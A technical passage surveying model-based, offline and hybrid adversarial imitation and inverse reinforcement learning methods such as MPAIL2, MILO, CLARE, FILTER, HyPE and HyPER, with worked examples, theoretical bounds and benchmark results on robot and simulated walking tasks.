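MPAIL2 learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes. The cloned policy was a diffusion model trained on the demonstrations, including their actions. It often missed the block and continued the movement anyway. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about ten minutes it began to go back and try again, without guidance from a demonstrator or reward labels.

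The best-checkpoint scores overstate the method's performance. Han and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten episodes and picked the best one afterwards, using labels of which trials had succeeded. They did this for every method that learned by practice, but someone without such labels would have to use the last checkpoint. It succeeded 68% of the time at pick and place, and 62% of the time at block pushing, where cloning succeeded 94% of the time. Picking the best checkpoint also raises scores by chance. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 68%, and each had 50 trials, the best score among them would average about 78%.

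Han and colleagues rebuilt the comparison methods with as many of MPAIL2's components as possible, so the column without a planner is a modified version of an earlier model-based method, and the column without a planner or model is a modified discriminator-actor-critic. This makes the comparisons useful for finding out which parts of MPAIL2 matter. Reinforcement learning with a reward and labelled demonstrations also scored 0% on every real task, but earlier robot experiments with that method nearly always used a pretrained image encoder, and these did not.

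Removing the model also left the encoder without predictions to train on, so it had to learn from the value network's error alone. The policy gives imagined returns only 5% of the weight, so the improvement from 0% to 16% may come mostly from a better encoder. The improvement from 16% to 82% is stronger evidence that the model itself helps, since the planner can't work without the model's predictions.

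The zeros reflect slow learning rather than an inability to learn. In simulation, where training lasted longer, the version without a planner or model reached 59% at pushing a block from images and 33% at pick and place, while MPAIL2 reached 73% and 50%.

### When the planner helps

Han and colleagues took MPAIL2's networks at several points in a simulated block-pushing task and ran them with and without planning to separate the planner's effect from that of the policy it trains.

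| Training iteration | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, success in % | 48 | 70 | 41 | 36 | 34 |
| Policy alone, success in % | 22 | 36 | 34 | 58 | 63 |

(The main results for this task give MPAIL2 73% to 82%, so the comparison within the table is more reliable than the absolute values.) Early in training, the reward changes quickly and the policy lags behind it, while the planner can use the new reward immediately. Later, the reward settles and the policy, which has learned from the planner's data, outperforms the planner. Han and colleagues suggest handing control to the policy at that point.

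The model's errors also limit the planner. On a real block-pushing run, the error in the predicted reward grew from 7% of the reward's normal variation at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps. Replacing the robot's action with a different one from the planner increased the one-step error by only about 9%, so the model had learned only a little about the effects of actions.

Keeping the reward out of the encoder's training was important. TD-MPC2, a planning method for tasks with a known reward, trains its encoder to predict reward and value as well as future states. When Han and colleagues trained their encoder this way with the learned reward, it mapped the demonstrations to almost a single point for part of training in four of five runs. The reward network could no longer distinguish the expert from the learner, and the average number of successes fell from 244 to 100.

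A model can also help a robot learn a second task in fewer episodes. A robot that had learned to push a block one way needed 60 episodes to reach its best score pushing it the other way, compared with 140 from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as transferring everything. For pick and place, the best success rate was 94% with transfer and 53% without. But at the last checkpoint, the rates for pick and place were 47% with transfer and 43% without, and for pushing they were 64% with transfer and 80% without. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) goes further by training the model by imitation in a simulator before the robot practises.

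### Model exploitation

When a learner optimises against a model, some of the behaviour it finds has a high predicted return only because the model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose model predicts that it can teleport through the walls of a maze.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. Suppose the walking robot can also use a careful gait that never falls and earns 0.9 per step. Over 50 steps, the model without falls predicts a return of 50 for the fast gait and 45 for the careful one. The true returns are 39.5 and 45, so planning in the model picks the worse gait. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It also derives a "safe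 horizon" within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur.

In adversarial imitation, the learner can also exploit errors in the reward. Dyna-AIL and MPAIL2 train their rewards on real transitions, so a transition that occurs only in the model can get a high reward by accident. V-MAIL trains its discriminator on imagined rollouts, so it can penalise those that differ from the expert's. But a learner may match the expert inside the model and still behave differently on the robot.

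Practice in the real environment corrects some of these errors. A robot that adopts the fast gait will fall, the falls enter the training data, and the next model predicts them. This correction requires real falls, and it works only if the robot keeps practising. Short rollouts and frequent replanning also reduce the opportunity to exploit the model's errors, as Dyna-AIL's results on Hopper suggest.

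A more direct remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* that the usual algorithms for learning a model and a policy together suit imitation poorly, and they treat the problem as careful fine-tuning instead. Their method trains several models and penalises disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty, so the policy is more conservative where the models have little data. This improved results on two difficult manipulation tasks with camera images. Similar penalties are even more important when the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot test its model.

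Too much caution can keep the learner away from the data it needs. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) proposes RECON, a method for choosing which real data to collect when practice is limited. It prioritizes the model uncertainty that matters for the demonstrated task, rather than exploring all of it, and uses imagined rollouts to predict which situations the learner can recover from.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues correct a trained model without further interaction with the environment. In their method, a person compares pairs of imagined rollouts from regions where the model is uncertain and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. The model is then adjusted to make that rollout more likely. The person must judge realism rather than success, because someone judging success might prefer a rollout in which the agent reaches the goal through a wall. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons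 raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the pairs came from random regions. A program that knew the true dynamics made the comparisons in these tests, so the results don't show how well people would do.

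## Learning from a fixed dataset with a learned model

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the learner never acts in the environment, so it can't correct its model through practice as a walking robot can. This restriction applies in a hospital, for example, where a learner can't try treatments on patients to find its model's errors. The learner has a fixed set of expert demonstrations and often a much larger set of transitions from less skilled behaviour. The larger set is a poor guide to what to do, but it records what happens after each action, so we can fit a dynamics model to it. The alternating loop then runs inside this model. The policy trains on simulated rollouts, and the reward update compares the expert's recorded visits with the learner's simulated ones.

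Since no real experience corrects the model, most methods lower the reward where the model is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common estimate, which Kolev and colleagues also use, is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

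### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Suppose the walking robot has three gaits, the expert uses the careful one, and the reward estimate is fixed. Suppose also that the learned model doesn't predict the falls caused by the fast gait.

| Gait | True reward per step | Predicted reward | Uncertainty, good coverage | Uncertainty, thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
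| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Shuffling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the data cover the careful gait well, the learner picks the fast gait if $\lambda$ is below 1/3, because the penalty is too weak, and shuffles if $\lambda$ is above 2, because the penalty is too strong. Values in between give the careful gait. When coverage is thin, no value of $\lambda$ gives the careful gait, and the learner switches from the fast gait to shuffling at $\lambda = 1$. A penalty can steer the learner towards the expert's behaviour only if the data make that behaviour look safer than the alternatives that exploit the model.

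### MILO: a penalty for disagreement

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, introduced MILO, which adds such a penalty to the older game between a policy and a reward. They write it with costs. In terms of reward, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\;J(\pi_E,r)-\hat J(\pi,\,r-b),$$

where $\hat J$ is the return inside the learned model and $b$ is the penalty. The practical version works as follows:

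1. Train four networks on the offline transitions to predict the change in state.
2. Set $b(s,a)$ to the largest distance between any two of their predictions.
3. Run the policy in the model, and set the reward weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's.
4. Improve the policy inside the model for the reward minus the penalty, with an extra cloning term that keeps it close to the expert's recorded actions.
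5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The theory uses a larger penalty. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the model's error, measured as the sum of absolute differences in next-state probabilities. The penalty is $b=H\min(\sigma,2)$, with the factor $H$ because one wrong transition can affect the reward of all the remaining steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's penalised return in the model then never exceeds its true return, so model errors cannot make a policy look better than it is. The expert's own policy is still available to the learner, and it pays a penalty only for model errors in places the expert goes. With high probability, this gives

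$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8H^2\,\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[\min(\sigma,1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}},$$

where $n_E$ is the number of expert state-action pairs, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate rewards, and the first average is over the expert's visits, rescaled to add up to 1.

The data therefore need to cover only the expert's state-action pairs, a condition that Chang and colleagues call partial coverage. They measure it by $C$, the largest ratio, for any pair, of the expert's visitation frequency to the dataset's. If the expert spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C$ is at least 100. With finitely many states, the first term shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ transitions, so this dataset would have to be at least 100 times as large as one with $C=1$ to give the same bound. With enough transitions, the second term dominates,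 and it grows only linearly with the horizon.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots. The data for each robot consisted of a million transitions from policies that earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return, plus very few expert pairs (100 for Humanoid). MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat cloning on all five. As in GAIL's tests, thinning out the expert data put cloning at a disadvantage. They then collected worse transition data to see how much MILO depends on coverage. The table gives returns as a percentage of the expert's.

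| Task | Original transitions | From a policy about half as good | From a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95 | 66 | 42 |
| Walker | 72 | 27 | 23 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant | 102 | 99 | 21 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 72 | 8 |

The second result on Ant suggests that the quality of the data-collecting policy is only a rough measure of coverage. Still, the fall from 96% to 1% on HalfCheetah shows that imitation can fail suddenly when the transitions no longer resemble the expert's.

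Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse and less stable. But the best penalty weight varied from $10^{-7}$ for Walker to $5\times10^{-4}$ for Humanoid, and this weight was the only setting that Chang and colleagues changed between tasks. In a real offline problem, there would be no test runs to tune it with.

### CLARE: caution inside the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, make the reward itself cautious. They give each recorded pair a weight $\beta(s,a)$ and choose the reward that minimises

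$$Z\sum\hat\rho_\pi\,r-\sum\rho_E\,r-\sum\beta\,\rho_D\,r+Z\,\psi(r).$$

Here $\hat\rho_\pi$ holds the learner's visits in the model, $\rho_E$ the expert's recorded visits and $\rho_D$ those in all the data together. Each set adds up to 1. The number $Z$ is 1 plus the average weight, and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward, as in GAIL. The update lowers the reward of pairs that the learner visits in the model and raises it for the expert's pairs and for others with positive weight. By the conjugate argument behind GAIL, the learner then moves as close as it can, inside the model, to the target visits

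$$\frac{\rho_E+\beta\,\rho_D}{Z}.$$

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues bound the loss in average reward per step, for rewards between −1 and 1. Apart from the sampling error in the demonstrations, the bound is

$$\sum\hat\rho_\pi\,c+2D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\rho_\pi,\rho_E),\qquad c(s,a)=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\text{model error at }(s,a),$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which also measures the model error. Suppose the learner matches the expert and then moves a share $m$ of its visits from a risky pair to the pair with the smallest $c$. The second term rises by $2m$, and the first falls by $m$ times the difference in $c$. The move pays off when that difference exceeds 2. With $\gamma=0.99$, this happens once the model error is about 0.01 above its minimum, so the theory tells the learner to abandon some of the expert's behaviour over quite small errors.

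The bound holds at any level of coverage but weakens as coverage gets thinner. The target also need not satisfy the flow equations. If the expert has to cross a bridge that the model predicts poorly, the target can leave out the bridge and still include the road beyond it, even though no policy can reach that road without crossing the bridge.

In practice, the algorithm estimates $c$ as the largest variance that any network in an ensemble predicts. It removes expert pairs whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold from the target and spreads their share evenly over all recorded pairs below the threshold, whether or not they came from the expert.

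With 5,000 expert and 5,000 random pairs, CLARE scored 2,874 on Walker, and the best other method scored 257. With 10,000 expert pairs, it almost matched the expert on Walker (4,990 against 5,010) but earned less than half the expert's return on HalfCheetah. A lower threshold improved the results that Yue and colleagues plot, but the best value depended on the task. They also tried ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with an existing cautious offline algorithm for the inner problem. This combination never scored above 114.

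### Maximum likelihood in a penalised model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, put the caution back into the inner problem. They look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta-\lambda u$ inside the learned model. Each round improves the policy for 20 episodes in the model, using an offline reinforcement learning algorithm called MOPO. It then samples one expert trajectory and one imagined trajectory and takes a gradient step on the reward.

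The expert's trajectories follow the real dynamics $P$ and the learner's follow the model $\hat P$, which complicates the gradient. Zeng and colleagues split the likelihood into two parts. The gradient of the first is the familiar difference in visits, with the learner's visits taken from the model. The second is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[V_\theta(s')\big]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V_\theta(s')\big]\Big],$$

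with $\rho_E$ rescaled to add up to 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's correction for finite recordings has a similar form, but there the difference comes from chance and here it comes from model error. The algorithm ignores the second part, which is small if the model is accurate on the expert's pairs.

It is therefore enough here too for the dataset to cover the state-action pairs the expert visits. The number of transitions the guarantee requires grows with the number of these pairs times the number of states the expert visits, divided by the square of the allowed error. The guarantee compares the learned reward with the best one for the same model and penalty, so it ensures close imitation only if some reward explains the expert well in that model. For linear rewards, every point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum.

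The table gives average returns with 5,000 expert transitions. The "medium" data are a million transitions from a partly trained policy, and the "mixed" data add transitions from an expert-level policy. Cloning uses only the demonstrations.

| Task and transition data | Maximum likelihood | CLARE | Cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 841 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
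| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 237 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Walker, mixed | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 3,015 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, mixed | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,512 |

On HalfCheetah, the choice of transition data affected the score far more than the number of demonstrations. The method scored about 7,700 with medium data, whether it had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 expert transitions, and about 11,000 with mixed data. On Hopper with medium data and 10,000 expert transitions, cloning scored 3,237 and the method scored 2,461, so using a learned model can also hurt performance when demonstrations are plentiful.

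CLARE's score of 841 on HalfCheetah is surprisingly low, since it scored 4,889 in its own paper's tests with 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium pairs. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE copies the lower-quality behaviour when most of the data comes from it. This can happen because of how CLARE weights the data. If 40% of the expert's pairs are above the threshold and all the other data are below it, non-expert behaviour makes up 25% of the target with 5,000 other pairs and almost 40% with a million. If every expert pair were above the threshold, non-expert behaviour would make up the whole target. Poor tuning of the threshold may also explain part of the gap.

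Maximum likelihood and Yue and colleagues' naive baseline both use a cautious offline algorithm for the inner problem, yet maximum likelihood succeeds. The baseline may therefore have failed because it had only 10,000 pairs or because of its implementation, rather than because of the basic idea.

The penalty can distort the learned reward. If the model is exact and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward $r^*$, then $r_\theta=r^*+\lambda u$ explains the expert perfectly, because subtracting the penalty $\lambda u$ gives $r^*$ again. The learned reward can then be too high by the size of the penalty where the expert visits states that the dataset barely covers. Zeng and colleagues reused a learned reward on a second dataset and got results similar to learning there directly. But they trained the new policy with MOPO, which applies its own penalty, so the test does not show that the reward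 would work without one.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the maximum-likelihood method as essentially a neural-network version of an older econometric technique, with the penalty as its one substantive addition. It considers the penalty useful and notes that other estimators could adopt it. How well any such penalty works depends on how accurately it measures uncertainty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often degrade performance, and replaces the single best-fitting model with a probability distribution over models. The variance that CLARE uses can also reflect randomness in the environment as well as a lack of data. On an icy road, it could stay high however much data we collected.

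Learned models have also improved. *World Models* reports that a diffusion model which predicts several future steps together did 44% better than one-step models on D4RL, the collection of datasets that Yue and Zeng used. It also warns that a model with low prediction error is not necessarily the most useful for choosing actions. *World4RL* (2025) refines robot policies entirely inside a diffusion model and had the best overall results among the model-based methods it compared on six manipulation tasks. Its model learned from 230 trajectories per task: 50 from an expert, 150 from a cloned policy and 30 from random actions. The cloned policy's trajectories probably help because they include states that a learner reaches by mistake, but collecting them requires running that policy in the environment.

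Other recent methods don't learn a model. Park (2025) criticises Zeng and colleagues' method as complex and computationally demanding. Park's alternative, *BiCQL-ML*, learns the reward together with a conservative value function. Park reports better results than behavioural cloning and two other model-free methods, but that comparison doesn't show whether dropping the model helps. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives expert data a reward of 1 and all other data a reward of 0.

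None of this supplies transitions that the dataset lacks. Pretraining in a simulator can. In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, simulator pretraining followed by training on fixed real data raised success rates on real robots by at least 113% compared with existing offline methods. RECON, the method from *Beyond Conservatism*, returns to the real environment and gives a separate exploration policy control for 150 of every 500 steps. When neither a simulator nor further interaction with the real environment is available, people can judge which imagined rollouts look realistic, as in RENEW. This works better for repairing a model than for building one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on a thousand recorded transitions.

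## The cost of the inner reinforcement learning problem

The alternating loop turns one imitation problem into a series of reinforcement learning problems. Each reward update changes which behaviour scores well, so the learner has to search again, and without a model every search requires steps in the real environment. Swamy and colleagues find this odd, because imitating an expert should be easier than discovering good behaviour without one.

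### A tree with a million leaves

Suppose a task has two actions and 20 steps, and every sequence of actions ends in a different final state. The possible paths form a tree with $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. The current reward is 1 at one leaf and 0 everywhere else. The learner gets no signal along the way about whether it is getting closer, so if it doesn't know the dynamics, it can only try leaves one at a time. In the worst case it needs 1,048,576 rollouts, or about 21 million steps. Adding one more step would double the number of rollouts.

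Swamy and colleagues use such a tree to prove that, on some problems with $|A|$ actions and a horizon of $H$, the standard loop needs at least on the order of $|A|^H$ interactions to reduce its gap from the expert's return to half the maximum possible return. Taking small policy steps, as GAIL does, doesn't avoid this, because the learner gets no reward until it reaches the right leaf. Ren and colleagues note that any adversarial method may have to solve such an exploration problem at least once.

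A learner with a dynamics model would not have to explore repeatedly. After exploring the environment fully once and storing every transition, it could plan a path to any leaf, so later reward updates would require computation but no further interaction.

The tree is easy for behavioural cloning, since a single demonstration shows the whole path. The bound therefore shows that the loop wastes information, not that imitation is hard. The loop uses the demonstrations to update the reward but not to guide the search for a policy.

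### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues put the demonstrations to use by starting the learner in states that the expert visited. Their first algorithm works backwards from the end of the task:

1. Put the learner in states the expert visited at the last step, try different actions, and choose a policy for that step.
2. Go back one step, start from the states the expert visited there, try different actions, and follow the policy already chosen for the rest of the task.
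3. Repeat until the first step.

At each step, the algorithm chooses its policy against the reward that most separates the expert from the learner. In the tree, if the reward is at the expert's leaf, the learner needs two rollouts at each of the 20 steps. This takes 40 rollouts and a total of $2\times(1+2+\dots+20)=420$ steps, instead of 21 million steps.

In general, each backward step needs at most on the order of

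$$\frac{H^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

interactions to choose a policy with error $\varepsilon$, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. There are $H$ backward steps, so the total grows with the fourth power of the horizon instead of exponentially.

The disadvantage is that errors can compound. If the average error per step is $\varepsilon$, the final policy can lose up to $\varepsilon H^2$, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. Suppose a learner falls off a cliff at the first of 20 steps with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. Its average error over the 20 steps is 0.005, but it loses $0.1\times20=2$ on average, which equals $0.005\times20^2$. The average error is small because only one in 20 starting states is from the first step,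 where the mistake happens.

Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but backward search can do better because it accounts for the learner's later mistakes. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, a road has three rows, the expert always stays in the middle, and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the task has 20 steps, and the learner's second-step policy moves down by mistake with probability 0.1. Cloning goes straight at the first step, as the expert does, and loses $0.1\times19=1.9$ on average. Backward search tries the alternatives and selects moving up first, so the later mistake only returns the learner to the middle row and nothing is lost.

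A practical version, FILTER, trains one policy for all time steps. Each rollout begins in one of the expert's states with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise begins normally. Swamy and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking tasks with 25 demonstrations, and on two mazes with a separate dataset. In the walking tasks, the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies faster than the same method without expert starts. An even mixture of the two kinds of start worked better for walking, while $\alpha=1$ worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

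All of these methods must be able to place the learner in any state the expert visited. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can put a real walking robot in mid-stride with every joint moving at the right speed.

Expert states can also be poor starting points if the learner can't do what the expert does. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there, so practising the second half is useless. They prove that adding starting states that the learner's best available policy would visit helps. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of less skilled robots may contain such states. In their experiments on simulated control and walking, results improved when the starting states better covered those the policy would visit.

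### One policy step per reward step

Another way to reduce the loop's computation is to solve the inner problem only partially in each round. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) alternate one policy step with one reward step. Zeng and others later adapted this method to offline data. Each round estimates the soft value $Q_k(s,a)$ of the current policy under the current reward and sets the new policy to $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_k(s,a)}$. It then updates the reward parameters $\theta$ as in the offline version, except that the learner's trajectory comes from the environment instead of a learned model.

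The policy can fall behind the reward. The reward update should use the visitation frequencies of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, but it uses those of a policy that is still improving. The method therefore has to run on two time scales, with the policy adapting faster than the reward changes.

Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, work out how large the lag can get. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between $Q_k$ and the soft-optimal values for the current reward. If the value estimates are exact, then

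$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the values change with the reward parameters. The policy step shrinks the old error by the discount factor $\gamma$, and the reward step adds some new error. If $\gamma=0.9$ and each reward step adds at most 0.01, the lag settles at no more than $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$. Making the reward steps ten times smaller makes this limit ten times smaller too.

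Only the reward has an explicit step size in this method. Over $K$ rounds it is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, and the policy always moves all the way to $\pi_{k+1}$. Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the likelihood, and the average gap between the logarithms of the current and soft-optimal policies, both shrink as

$$O\big(K^{-1/2}\big)+O(\varepsilon_{\text{app}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the largest error in the value estimates. A small gradient means that the reward is close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit.

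This guarantee bounds the number of rounds rather than the number of interactions with the environment, so it does not contradict the exponential lower bound. It assumes the learner can estimate values accurately for *every* state and action. In the tree, that would require finding the rewarded leaf, so all the exploration happens during value estimation and is not included in the number of rounds.

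Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, call the assumption of accurate values intractable in practice. They note that the 2022 implementation ran several steps of soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, and so had no guarantee. Their version updates a neural network's value estimates once per round with step size $K^{-3/4}$, and updates the reward with a step size proportional to $K^{-\sigma}$. Their theorem gives the same rate for any $\sigma$ from 1/8 to 7/8, but the reward takes smaller steps than the values only if $\sigma$ is above 3/4.

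With very wide networks, the method provably approaches a globally optimal reward, meaning one that fits the demonstrations as well as possible. But the error bound shrinks only as $K^{-1/8}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. In the experiments, the policy trains for ten episodes between reward steps instead of taking a single update.

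With five expert trajectories, the 2022 method scored 5,157 on Ant, compared with 2,972 for GAIL and about 5,857 for the expert. On Humanoid, it scored 5,282, compared with 3,175 for GAIL and about 5,339 for the expert. These are good results, but every method trained until it converged, so the scores measure the quality of the final policy rather than how much interaction the single loop saves.

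### Competing with the expert instead of the best policy

Ren and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts by not requiring the policy to be optimal. Suppose the reward estimate in the tree is 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at a leaf nobody has visited yet. The optimal policy goes to the second leaf, and finding that leaf could take a million rollouts. But the goal is to imitate the expert, so a reward of 1 should be enough.

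To make this precise, let $f_t$ be the reward in round $t$ and $\pi_t$ the policy. The expert-relative regret after $T$ rounds is an upper limit on the expert's total lead:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_E,f_t)-J(\pi_t,f_t)\big]\;\le\;\text{Reg}_\pi(T).$$

Ren and colleagues prove that the mixture $\bar\pi$ of all the policies then satisfies

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T}+\frac{R_T}{T}$$

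for the true reward $r$, where $R_T$ is the regret of the reward updates. The proof is the earlier no-regret argument with one change. That argument used the optimality of each $\pi_t$ to conclude that the expert's average lead under the chosen rewards is at most zero. Here the lead may be positive, and its average appears in the bound.

The learner's policies only need to compete with the expert on average across rounds. If the expert scores 3 more than the learner in one round and 1 less in each of the next three, the differences sum to zero and the policies count as competitive. The proofs of Swamy and colleagues required the learner to compete with the expert in every round. The weaker requirement is important for methods that learn a model, because a poor early model can make the learner do badly in a few rounds.

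### HyPE: expert data in the replay buffer

A learner can compete with the expert without special starting states if it trains on the expert's transitions as well as its own. This is hybrid reinforcement learning, and Ren and colleagues build a model-free method called HyPE on it. The paper's pseudocode treats $f$ as a cost, so in terms of reward each round has these steps:

1. Change the reward $f$ in the direction that increases $J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f)$.
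2. Run the policy in the real environment and collect a batch of rollouts.
3. Add an equal batch of expert trajectories.
4. Fit a value function to the combined data under the new reward, and improve the policy with it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before the next reward update.

In the tree, one demonstration contains all 20 transitions on the way to the expert's leaf. The learner can train its value function on these transitions to predict the reward this path leads to, so it doesn't have to find the leaf by chance.

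With $M$ inner steps per reward update, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;H^2\,O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt M}\right)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

If $M$ grows in proportion to $H^2$, the first term grows only linearly with the horizon. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the value functions and the environment satisfy strong conditions. The practical version is soft actor-critic with expert data in its replay buffer.

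### HyPER: expert starts inside a learned model

HyPER, the model-based method, combines expert data with expert starting states. A real robot can't jump to an arbitrary state, but a learned model can begin a rollout anywhere. Each round of HyPER has four steps:

1. Update the reward as in HyPE.
2. Run the policy in the real environment and add an equal batch of expert trajectories.
3. Update the dynamics model to make the next states in this combined data more likely.
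4. Improve the policy inside the model, starting its rollouts from states the expert visited.

The real environment now serves only to show what the current policy does, and all trial and error takes place in the model. The guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;\big(\bar\varepsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M}\big)H^2+\frac{R_T}{T},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_\pi$ is the average error of the policy search. The model's error $\bar\varepsilon_M$ is a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next states. The average covers the visits of the expert and the learner, which is why the model trains on both. Its accuracy elsewhere doesn't matter.

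Using a model therefore adds $2H^2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M}$ to the bound on the difference in return. With $\bar\varepsilon_M=0.0001$ and 20 steps, this term is 8, while the largest possible difference is 40 (rewards lie between −1 and 1). Doubling the horizon quadruples the term, and halving the term requires reducing the model error to a quarter. At 1,000 steps, which is typical for simulated walking, the same error gives 20,000, ten times the largest possible difference. The bound is therefore useful for seeing what HyPER depends on, but it cannot explain why the method works on long tasks.

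| | FILTER | HyPE | HyPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search takes place in | Environment | Environment | Learned model |
| Starts from expert states | In the environment | No | In the model |
| Needs the expert's actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main source of error | Compounding mistakes | Too few inner steps | Model error |

Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when a simulator allows arbitrary starting states, and HyPER when the dynamics are easy to model, especially if several tasks share them. HyPE has the fewest requirements.

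Learning a model does not remove the need for interaction. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the interaction required when demonstrations are scarce compared with the complexity of the possible dynamics. The bound grows with that complexity and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss. The paper's model-based method comes close to this bound.

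### Walking robots and mazes

Ren and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking tasks, giving each method the same 64 demonstrations. Cloning alone can match the expert with that much data, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The model-free methods trained for 1 million environment steps and HyPER for only 150,000. HyPE and HyPER still earned the highest returns, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. They outperformed FILTER, perhaps because FILTER uses the expert's states but not the expert's actions.

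HyPER needs fewer real environment steps than HyPE but more computation. On Ant and Hopper, it makes 30 policy updates per real step, or 4.5 million over 150,000 steps. HyPE averages one update per step, for a total of about 1 million. HyPER's extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot but may not be in a fast simulator.

HyPER also needs a lot of data to learn its model. With five demonstrations instead of 64, it did rather poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free methods. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model was inaccurate and suggest also training it on other recordings. Methods that learn a model can still work with few demonstrations, as MPAIL2 did with 10 to 15 on real robots.

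The hardest test was a large maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross to reach a goal. Earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, earned no reward. HyPE earned some, but less than cloning, and it beat cloning only when Ren and colleagues let it start from expert states in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without such starts, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the environment interaction that HyPE with expert starts needed.

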